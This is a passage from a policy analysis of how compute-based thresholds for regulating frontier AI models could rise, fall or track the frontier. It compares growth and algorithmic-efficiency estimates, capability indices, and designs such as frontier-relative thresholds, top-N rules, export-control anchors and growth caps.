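A short history of rapid growth may explain the high end. The known total rose from four at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later. If it had kept growing sixfold a year, it would have passed 400 by August 2026, and a wide interval around that curve could easily reach 2,000. Growth was fast because the frontier had only just passed the threshold, and it was bound to slow. Epoch AI's public list had 33 models in mid-2025, near the bottom of the range. The figure of 2,007 is more useful as an example of the risk of extrapolating directly from a new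 count than as a planning estimate.

### Thresholds that are too high or too low

With a fixed threshold, a regulator that relies on too high a projection hires examiners it does not need, and one that relies on too low a projection has too few. Errors are more serious when the threshold rises along the projected path. Too high a projection then raises the threshold too fast, so models near the frontier escape scrutiny, while too low a projection leaves more models above the threshold than the regulator can examine.

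Erben and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A threshold that covers many models could hold back research institutions and smaller developers, while one that covers few could weaken oversight of potentially transformative systems.

The algebra gives a rough idea of the size of each error. Suppose a regulator sets its threshold at one tenth of a path that grows 4.6 times a year, intending to cover one order of magnitude and about 15 new models annually. After *t* years, the threshold actually covers

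1 + t × log₁₀(g / 4.6)

orders of magnitude below the largest run. If actual growth is 3, this falls to 0.44 after three years. The threshold covers about seven new models, and eight others within a factor of ten of the frontier escape it. If actual growth is 6, the threshold covers about 20 models after three years, a third more than the regulator planned for.

A regulator would notice a threshold that is too low sooner than one that is too high, because notifications would pile up. If the threshold is too high, the regulator receives few notifications, but that could equally mean that developers are training fewer large models. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if it knows about them.

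A regulator can lower the risk of missing models by scheduling threshold increases using a growth rate from the lower part of the plausible range. If it assumes fourfold annual growth and actual growth is fivefold, it covers one or two extra models for each year that passes, assuming 15 models per order of magnitude of compute. That seems worth accepting for the lower risk, unless the regulator is already at capacity or the duties are very costly for the developers concerned.

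### What a shorter review period changes

If the regulator resets the path to the actual frontier every *h* years, the error from a wrong growth rate cannot exceed a factor of (ĝ / g)^h. The next table shows the threshold just before each review for the same regulator, which projects growth by a factor of 4.6 a year and aims to cover 15 new models a year.

| Time between reviews | If actual growth is 3 | If actual growth is 6 |
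|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.2 times too high, covers 14 | 1.1 times too low, covers 16 |
| One year | 1.5 times too high, covers 12 | 1.3 times too low, covers 17 |
| Three years | 3.6 times too high, covers 7 | 2.2 times too low, covers 20 |

With reviews every six months, the choice between these growth rates hardly matters. Frequent reviews remove less of the error from random shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, with five past changes, shortening the forecast from three years to one halves the typical error on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier example, this reduces the error from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 1.9.

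Frequent reviews do not correct a wrong starting value. If every review uses an estimate of the frontier that is double the true value, the threshold is always twice as high as it should be. It then covers about ten or eleven models instead of 15, even if the growth rate is right. Better information about current training runs helps a regulator that reviews its threshold twice a year more than a better forecast does.

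Old data also lengthen the projection. A regulator that relied on public estimates in November 2026 would start from a run that was 16 months old. By the end of a six-month review period, it would be projecting 22 months ahead, and growth rates of 3x and 6x a year would give thresholds that differ by a factor of 3.6. If it started from a current figure for the largest run, the thresholds would differ by a factor of 1.4.

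## Should the baseline measure compute or capability?

A regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced models needs a compute baseline and a threshold that rises over time. If it wants to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, its threshold has to fall, because better algorithms and data let developers reach that level with less compute. How fast it should fall is very uncertain, since estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. A regulator could avoid estimating how much compute a capability level requires by measuring capability directly, but only after a developer has trained the model. Compute is therefore more practical as a first filter, and capability measures are better for checking whether that filter catches the right models.

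### How far the two thresholds diverge

Suppose that developers need *a* times less training compute each year to reach a given capability. If a threshold of T₀ marks that capability today, the threshold that marks it after *t* years is

T(t) = T₀ / a^t

The table applies this to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its costs are scaled down from Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for a run of that size, without adjusting for any later fall in chip prices.

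| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after three years | Cost of a run at that threshold | Time until the threshold reaches 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $32,000 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^21 | $1,700 | 1.7 years |

If compute grows 4.6 times a year, a threshold that kept pace with the largest training run would instead rise to 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 21,000 times the middle figure in the table. The ratio between the two thresholds grows each year by a factor of almost 28, the product of the two rates (4.6 × 6).

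Once a falling threshold reached 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, the presumption of systemic risk would cover nearly all such models. Hundreds of models had already passed that level by May 2025. A falling threshold is also much harder to predict than a rising one. After three years, efficiency gains of 3 and 16 times a year give thresholds that differ by a factor of 150, while growth of 3 and 6 times a year in the largest training run gives thresholds that differ by a factor of only eight.

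OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from August 2025, shows why a regulator might want to lower the threshold anyway. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that its training used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3. The original GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Epoch AI's capability index gives gpt-oss-20b 137 points and GPT-4 126, so the newer model is probably more capable, yet only GPT-4's training compute is above the EU's threshold. Between the two models, training compute fell more than sixtyfold in 29 months, or nearly sixfold a year.

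Heim and Koessler describe the efficiency gain as an upper limit on how quickly the threshold might need to fall. It could fall more slowly if a given capability becomes less dangerous, either because defenders gain as much from it as attackers or because society gets better at withstanding attacks. Regulators may also learn that models they had worried about pose little risk. Cheaper chips are a weaker reason to raise the threshold, because they let more developers reach it without making models at that level any safer.

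Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a much stricter regime, in which governments ban training runs above a threshold and lower it whenever developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model beneath it. Barnett thinks this would probably become unworkable if algorithms kept improving, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train such a model. A rule that only requires notification would become impractical much sooner, since few regulators could process a notification for every training run that costs a few thousand dollars.

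### Why the efficiency estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring two different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better algorithms. Catch-up progress may be faster, because developers can train on an existing model's output and already know that the goal is achievable. A threshold that marks a fixed capability depends on catch-up progress.

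The best-known estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues derived it in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023, using the models' accuracy in predicting text and counting only pre-training. Epoch AI, using updated data, gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The method assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have had the best algorithms, which makes the effects of compute and algorithms hard to separate. Correcting for this could lower the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten.

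Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores (results on standard tests) instead. They placed each model's capability C on a single scale and related it to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. Only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute is

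e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to set *k*. The estimated gain is 5 times a year with the first Llama generation, 4 with the second and 20 with Llama 3.1, and the intervals together run from 1 to 50. If Ho and colleagues follow the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk where Barnett also works. The analysis measures catch-up directly, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve scores on this index, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. The median line implies a gain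 of 16 times a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgment, gives about 60 times a year.

The rates for individual scores range from 2 to almost 30,000 times a year, and some lines are based on only two models. A commenter on the post thought this spread suggested the method is unreliable, and suspected that two unusually compute-intensive models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, were responsible for the result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The author's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

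Epoch AI gives an extreme example of what can go wrong with so few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the historical gain by experiment. They removed individual innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, while the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They attribute most of the remaining gain to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance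 between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. In their experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the constant rates in the first table probably exaggerate how far a threshold should fall. An innovation of this kind saves less in a smaller run, so the yearly saving would shrink as the threshold came down. But they extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10^18. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training, which may explain much of the recent gain.

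| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median | Least compute used to reach a score, 2023–2025 | 16 | not stated |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 | not stated |

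*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects two more estimates near the low end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year, and a separate analysis of falling prices for open models gave about 3× a year.

MIRI's analysis is the most relevant to a fixed capability threshold, but it has some of the noisiest data. The estimates based on text prediction cover a longer period and leave out post-training, so they are probably too low for current models. A gain well above 3 times a year seems likely, but the evidence does not support writing any single rate into a rule that would compound it for years.

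### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, if efficiency improves threefold each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years after the reference date has an effective compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If it improves 16-fold each year, the same run has an effective compute of 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP. A fixed threshold in effective compute is equivalent to a falling threshold in ordinary compute, and is just as uncertain.

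AI companies adopted effective compute in their own safety policies. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that used it to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Those policies date from 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to current practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, and the new version took effect in February 2026.

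A company can compare its own models using data that outsiders do not have. To calculate effective compute, a regulator would need to know a lot about the developer's algorithms and would first have to choose a measure of performance. Text-prediction error changes smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to danger. Benchmark scores are more relevant but easier to manipulate. The regulator also could not calculate it reliably before training. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation, though they considered it highly promising for further research.

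Gundlach and colleagues show that when gains depend on scale, efficiency can grow exponentially relative to one older algorithm but not at all relative to another. A legal definition would therefore have to name a reference algorithm as well as a reference date, and the choice could change which models the law covers.

### A capability index as a baseline

A baseline could also project capability itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, because any single benchmark stops being useful once the best models approach a perfect score. Ho and colleagues, whose method it uses, assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

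score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 5, GPT-4 would score 12 per cent and GPT-5 would score 96 per cent.

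Ho and colleagues fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Globaia explains that the published index uses the same method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar acceleration, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. A baseline fitted to the earlier period would have fallen behind by about seven points each year, or about half a year's progress at the new rate.

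The earlier equation for C gives a rough estimate of how much of this progress a compute baseline would track. On the paper's scale, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grows 4.6 times a year, it accounts for 0.168 × ln 4.6, or about 0.26 units. Better algorithms and data account for the other 0.30 (the two parts don't sum exactly to 0.55 because of rounding). A baseline of raw compute would therefore capture slightly less than half of the improvement, though this share is only as reliable as the estimate of *k*.

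The index has drawbacks as a legal reference. Epoch AI refits it as new models and benchmarks appear, so old scores can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, while a later table lists it at 153.1. The difference is less than a month of progress, but a legal threshold would need a rule on which edition counts. Uncertainty in the scores is a bigger problem. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress.

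A single number also hides differences between models that could matter for safety. Claude models tend to do better on coding tests than their overall capability predicts, and worse on tests that involve images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could miss a model with a modest overall score but unusually strong coding skills. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks favour subjects such as mathematics and reasoning and lack realism.

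### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, has a measure that is easier to interpret, called the 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The logarithm of the horizon rises in roughly a straight line, which makes it suitable for a baseline, but the slope depends on the year the fit starts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon doubles every 89 days if the fit starts in 2024 and every 131 days if it starts in 2023. The full series since 2019 gives a doubling time of about 196 days. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 5,000-fold at the fastest rate, 330-fold at the middle one and 50-fold at the slowest. A correction METR made in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with these differences.

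The tests also have too few difficult tasks for the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. Regulators currently couldn't reliably test whether a model had crossed a threshold set at a one-week horizon. To measure that, METR would need much longer tasks and people to attempt them for comparison.

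Ho and colleagues partly address this by converting their capability scores into time horizons. Across the models with both measures, the fit explains 85 per cent of the variation. If capability keeps rising at its recent rate, the conversion gives a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But the estimate extrapolates from much shorter tasks, so it cannot replace the missing tests.

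### Where capability comes from besides pre-training

DeepSeek's models show how much reinforcement learning can add. V3, released in December 2024, scores 133 on the ECI. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 and released a month later, scores 140. That difference equals about half a year of frontier progress. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though its training run was smaller.

Counting reinforcement learning as training compute only partly corrects this, because reinforcement learning may add more capability than pre-training with the same compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training that lets a model benefit from longer reasoning can take very little compute. It also notes that reinforcement learning requires less communication between chips than pre-training, which makes it easier to spread over several sites and could make it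 harder to monitor.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, has a similar effect. The small model acquires much of the larger one's ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and needed 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates of a small model's training compute usually leave out the teacher's training. But distillation requires a capable teacher, so it spreads existing capabilities more than it advances the frontier. It is therefore a bigger problem for a regulator that wants to cover every model above a fixed capability than for one that wants to cover the most advanced models.

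Developers and users can also get more capability by using more compute when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or by producing many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that uses a lot of inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the direction is right. The paper also points to software that gives a model tools and memory, and to compression that lets capable models run on consumer hardware. None of these necessarily adds to training compute.

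Barnett notes, however, that if dangerous tasks require a great deal of extra inference compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring in the regime he considers. Most current laws don't provide for such monitoring, so a training threshold would leave the risk from extra inference compute unaddressed.

### Compute as a filter despite the criticism

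The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As *Beyond Training* summarises her view, the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, and models trained with less compute can be riskier, partly because capability also depends on how people deploy a model. She therefore expected thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the threshold's purpose, because even a crude proxy can serve as a first filter if evaluations follow. *Beyond Training* criticizes thresholds but also keeps them as a useful early screen that other rules must supplement.

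This reply works well against the objection that some models above the threshold are harmless, because evaluations can identify the harmless ones. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which a regulator may never evaluate. Heim and Koessler suggested a roughly tenfold margin to allow for later improvements in post-training. They estimated that the known gains from post-training were equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times the training compute, so their margin would not cover the top of that range. They also expected that post-training would rarely let a model overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 is consistent with this, but it shows that smaller differences in compute have become a poor guide to which model is more capable.

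This problem affects a threshold some distance below the frontier less than one just beneath it. The lower threshold would probably have covered both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, regardless of which used more compute. It would still miss small distilled models with the capabilities of earlier frontier models. A regulator that considers those capabilities dangerous would need to test selected models below the threshold. It could use an index such as the ECI to choose them, because released models have benchmark scores even when their developers do not disclose training compute.

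## How can a threshold be tied to the baseline?

A regulator can write yearly threshold increases into the rule, keep the threshold at a set distance below the largest training run, or cover a fixed number of the most advanced models. Two other designs, both from American export policy, set the threshold relative to the best openly published model or the best Chinese chip. A growth cap goes further by limiting the largest run itself. For a regulator that wants to examine about fifteen leading models a year, a threshold one order of magnitude below the frontier trend looks like the best fit, provided the regulator can find out how large the biggest runs are. No compute law now in force uses any of these designs.

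The table compares the designs on a single path, with all figures in FLOP. The path starts from Grok 4, the largest known model in September 2025 according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). It uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and growth of 4.6 times a year, and it assumes that developers release 15 new models a year in each tenfold range of compute.

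| Design | Rule used here | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, no limit | Grows 4.6 times a year | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 4.9 × 10^28 |
| Scheduled increase | Doubles every six months | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| Frontier-relative | A tenth of the largest run | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 4.9 × 10^27 |
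| Top 20 | The 20th-largest new model | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| Open-weight anchor | 10^26, or the best open model if higher | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 8.6 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^27 |
| Growth cap | Largest run may double each year | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 |
| Falling treaty limit | Falls sixfold each year | 5.0 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^23 |

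No training run may exceed the growth cap or the treaty limit, while models above the other thresholds need a licence or face extra duties. The chip proposal is missing from the table because it limits hardware sales, not training runs.

### A scheduled increase

The simplest design fixes a starting threshold T₀ and a yearly factor *s* in advance:

T(t) = T₀ × s^t

If the regulator follows Erben and colleagues in allowing for a doubling every six months, *s* is 4. The largest run on the path grows slightly faster than that, so a threshold that starts at one-tenth of the largest run's compute is at one-fifteenth after three years. The threshold then covers about 18 new models a year instead of 15.

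The main advantage is certainty. A company planning a run for next year can look up the threshold that will apply, and nobody has to determine what other companies have trained.

A schedule also preserves the initial gap between the threshold and the largest training run. If the EU's 10^25 threshold rose 4.6-fold a year from the start of the path, it would stay at one-fiftieth of the largest run and cover about 25 new models every year. A regulator that wanted to cover 15 would first have to raise the starting threshold.

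The weakness of a fixed schedule is that it keeps raising the threshold even if the frontier stops growing. A threshold that quadruples every year would overtake the largest run in 20 months if that run stopped growing, and in 3.3 years if it still doubled every year. A legislature could reduce this risk by making each increase conditional, for example on someone having trained a model with at least five times the compute of the new threshold. The regulator would then need some information about the frontier, but only enough to tell whether the condition had been met.

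A rising threshold can also stop covering older models. Under the fourfold schedule, a model at the frontier on the first day would fall below the threshold 20 months later, even though it would be just as capable and people might still be using it. A rule could avoid this by judging each model against the threshold in force on the day its training began. That would also settle which threshold applies to a run under way when the number changes.

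### A distance from the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold divides the largest run, C(t), by a fixed distance *d*:

T(t) = C(t) / d

Kumar and Manning estimated how many models this would cover if *d* were 10. Their median estimate is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals from about 6 to about 35. Over the same four years, their median estimate of new models above the fixed threshold of 10^25 rises from 22 to 48.

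The count is stable because the growth rate drops out. In their model, runs within a factor of ten of the largest use about 90 per cent of the compute that goes into training released models. A typical one of these runs is about a third the size of the largest, or more exactly 1/√10 of it. If the largest run takes a share *s* of the total, the number of models in the range is therefore roughly

0.9 × √10 / s ≈ 2.8 / s

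A share of one fifth gives 14 models. By the same shortcut, a share of nearly half corresponds to 6 models, and a share of 8 per cent to 35. Under this design, the regulator's workload depends on how concentrated frontier training is, and hardly at all on how fast compute grows.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run can jump when a new model sets a record, which is the practical reason to tie it to the trend instead. Before February 2025, Epoch AI knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been at most 10^25. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 on the day of its release, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 4.06 × 10^25, would have fallen below it without any change to the model. A tenth of a trend line growing fourfold a year from Gemini Ultra would have been 2.5 × 10^25 that month, so Llama would have stayed above the threshold.

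A threshold tied to the trend still depends on current data. Someone relying on published estimates in November 2026 would have kept the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, when it should have been 3.8 × 10^26 by then on the illustrative path. The outdated threshold would have covered about 28 new models a year, nearly twice as many as intended. Erben and colleagues add that a threshold linked to the frontier makes planning harder for developers, and that companies could time their disclosures to move it.

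They also object that this design takes no account of better algorithms, and the illustrative path shows how quickly that could matter. Suppose that developers need six times less compute each year to match an earlier model. The compute needed to match the first frontier model falls while the threshold rises, and the two meet after

ln 10 / ln(4.6 × 6) ≈ 0.7 years

Another developer could therefore match the capabilities of a frontier run about eight months later without crossing the threshold. The delay would be ten or eleven months if efficiency tripled each year, and six months if it rose 16-fold each year.

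Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training gives more developers access to any given level of performance, but also raises the performance each developer can achieve on its budget, so the largest investors tend to stay ahead. A frontier-relative threshold therefore covers the companies most likely to discover a new dangerous capability, but misses those that later copy it. Erben and colleagues accept this gap and would use other regulatory tools to deal with the spread of older capabilities, lowering the threshold only as a last resort.

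### The N most advanced models

Erben and colleagues' aim of covering the ten to twenty most advanced models can itself serve as the rule. In one version, they describe it as covering the N models with the most training compute in each assessment period, with N chosen after a market analysis of the frontier laboratories. If developers release *n* models in each tenfold range, the threshold is

T(t) = C(t) / 10^(N/n)

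If each tenfold range of training compute contains 15 models, the top 10 include runs up to about 4.6 times smaller than the largest, and the top 20 include runs up to about 22 times smaller. The top-N rule is then a frontier-relative threshold whose distance below the largest run depends on N.

The top-N and frontier-relative rules respond differently when *n*, the number of models a year within each range, changes. If only six models a year fell within each range, the twentieth-largest would be more than three orders of magnitude below the frontier. After two years on the illustrative path, it would be at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's present threshold. If 35 models fell within each range, the twentieth-largest would be within a factor of four of the largest. A top-N rule therefore gives the regulator a predictable workload but a threshold that could move several hundredfold, while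 a frontier-relative rule keeps the threshold at a constant distance from the frontier and lets the workload vary.

Under a pure ranking, a developer cannot know before training whether its model will be among the top 20, because that depends on what competitors release later in the period. The regulator could instead publish a compute threshold based on the previous year's ranking, but on the projected path the frontier would have grown 4.6-fold by the time the threshold expired. Last year's top-20 threshold would then cover about 30 new models. Multiplying it by the baseline's growth rate would correct for this, and is probably the best use of a baseline in this design.

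There is also no reason to expect that the number of dangerous models will always be twenty. If thirty companies trained models at the frontier, the rule would leave out at least ten of them. A few companies could fill most of the twenty places. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Ranking companies by their largest model would spread the places more widely, but the regulator would still have to decide which of each company's models to examine.

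### The best open model

The AI Diffusion Framework's licence requirement for closed models above 10^26 operations had an exception tied to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model were exempt, even above that number. If power means training compute, the effective threshold was

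T(t) = the larger of 10^26 and O(t)

where O(t) is the compute used to train the best open model.

The framework did use compute in a related test for models that developers build from open-weight ones. According to National Law Review, these were controlled only if the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. A quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, so this limit would have started to rise once the most advanced open-weight model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

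Suppose the best open model at the start of the path used as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. The 10^26 floor would apply for the first seven months. If open models then kept pace with the frontier, the threshold would rise with them to 8.6 × 10^26 two years into the path. It would stay at 10^26 if open-model developers stopped scaling up.

The logic is sound for export controls, because requiring a licence to export a closed model protects very little if a foreign government can download a better one. The regulator also needs no forecast and can inspect the reference model directly, although it may still have to estimate that model's training compute.

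The design would be much less suitable for safety duties. A model can still be dangerous when a similar one is freely available, and wide availability may give the authorities more reason to study its capabilities. A single company could also raise the threshold for everyone by publishing one very large model. A Chinese company's release, for example, could free American companies from an American control.

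The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also contained a threshold relative to the individual model. It generally barred approved data-centre operators from training controlled models outside a list of trusted countries without permission, but it let them fine-tune such models there using up to 25 per cent of the original training operations. This allowance grows with the model's training compute. After two years on the path, an operator could have used 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP to fine-tune a frontier model, 26 times the compute at which the framework's controls began.

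The anchor was never properly tested, because the department dropped the rule. The department promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### The best Chinese chip

On 25 August 2025, John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for exports of AI chips to China in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wrote as chairman of the committee, which deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A July letter from the committee had already suggested a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above Chinese capability (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Both letters were requests to the Department of Commerce, not bills.

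The August proposal has two limits. The first would bar American companies from selling China chips more than marginally better than the best chip China can itself produce at a commercially relevant scale. The second would cap China's total AI computing power, from domestic and imported chips together, at 10 per cent of America's. The department would define the first limit with four measures it already uses: processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. It would update that limit each year using an intelligence assessment of Chinese chipmaking.

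Moolenaar objected to using American technology as the yardstick, for example by selling China the fourth-best American chip. Under such a rule, China could buy better chips whenever American chips improved, whereas his proposal would allow better chips only when Chinese manufacturing improved. The limit on total compute would keep a buyer from making up for weak chips by buying many of them.

The second limit may be looser than it sounds. The letter cites an official projection that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies deployed around 14 million. If all chips were equally powerful and the 10 per cent limit applied to one year's additions, China could add 1.4 million chips. Imports could make up 1.2 million of these, six times Huawei's projected output.

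The 10 per cent limit translates roughly into training compute. If American and Chinese companies devote the same share of their national compute to their largest runs, the largest Chinese run would be a tenth the size of the largest American one, a lag of 18 months on the illustrative path. China could shorten the lag by concentrating more of its chips on a single run.

The letter does not define "marginal", and outsiders could not check a threshold based on secret intelligence. The rule would also affect the Chinese chipmaking capability that sets the threshold. Moolenaar wants American sales to keep China dependent on American hardware, which implies less demand for Chinese chips and slower improvement in them, so the threshold would rise slowly too. But if restrictions led Beijing to invest more in its own industry, better Chinese chips would raise the limit on American exports.

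The administration took a different approach. In December 2025, Nellis reported for Reuters that President Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, the predecessor of its flagship chips, to China. Moolenaar asked Lutnick to explain the decision. Selling the previous generation of American chips looks much more like the standard Moolenaar had argued against.

### A cap on growth

A growth cap limits how much the largest permitted run can increase each year. OpenAI floated the general idea in 2023, when it suggested that leading developers might agree to limit yearly growth at the frontier, without proposing a number. If the cap allows growth by a factor of *c* and the baseline grows by a factor of *g*, the capped path reaches the baseline's level for year *t* after

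t × ln g / ln c

years. With a cap of 2 and baseline growth of 4.6, the baseline's two-year level of 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP arrives after 4.4 years, a delay of 2.4 years. The delay keeps growing, because each further year of baseline growth takes 2.2 years under the cap.

A company needs only the starting value and the cap to know whether it is complying. Claims about what the cap achieves also require the baseline, and are very sensitive to it. The next table gives the delay in reaching the baseline's two-year level.

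| Yearly cap | Baseline growth of 3 | Baseline growth of 4.6 | Baseline growth of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 5.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 3 | None | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |

The delay in capability would be shorter than these delays in compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year with or without the cap, effective compute grows 13.8 times a year on the baseline and 6 times a year under a cap of 2. The delay then falls from 2.4 years to 0.9. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the delay is 0.7 years. The cap might slow algorithmic progress if researchers need very large runs to test their ideas, or speed it up if companies move the compute they cannot use for training into experiments.

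A cap on individual runs could also lead to more runs. Kumar and Manning project that total AI compute grows about 4.1 times a year. If the largest run only doubled each year while total compute grew at that rate, the largest run's share of training compute would roughly halve every year. By the formula for frontier-relative thresholds, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest would rise from 15 to about 31 after one year and 63 after two. This assumes that companies use the spare compute to train more models of the permitted size, but they might well use it to serve customers. Even so, a regulator that adopted both a growth cap and a frontier-relative threshold should not assume that the number will stay at 15 a year.

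The rule must also specify whose last run sets the limit. If each company may only double its own largest run, newcomers cannot catch up with the leader. If every company may train up to twice the industry's record, newcomers can catch up, but one company's run raises the limit for all. A ceiling written as a number for each year avoids both problems.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

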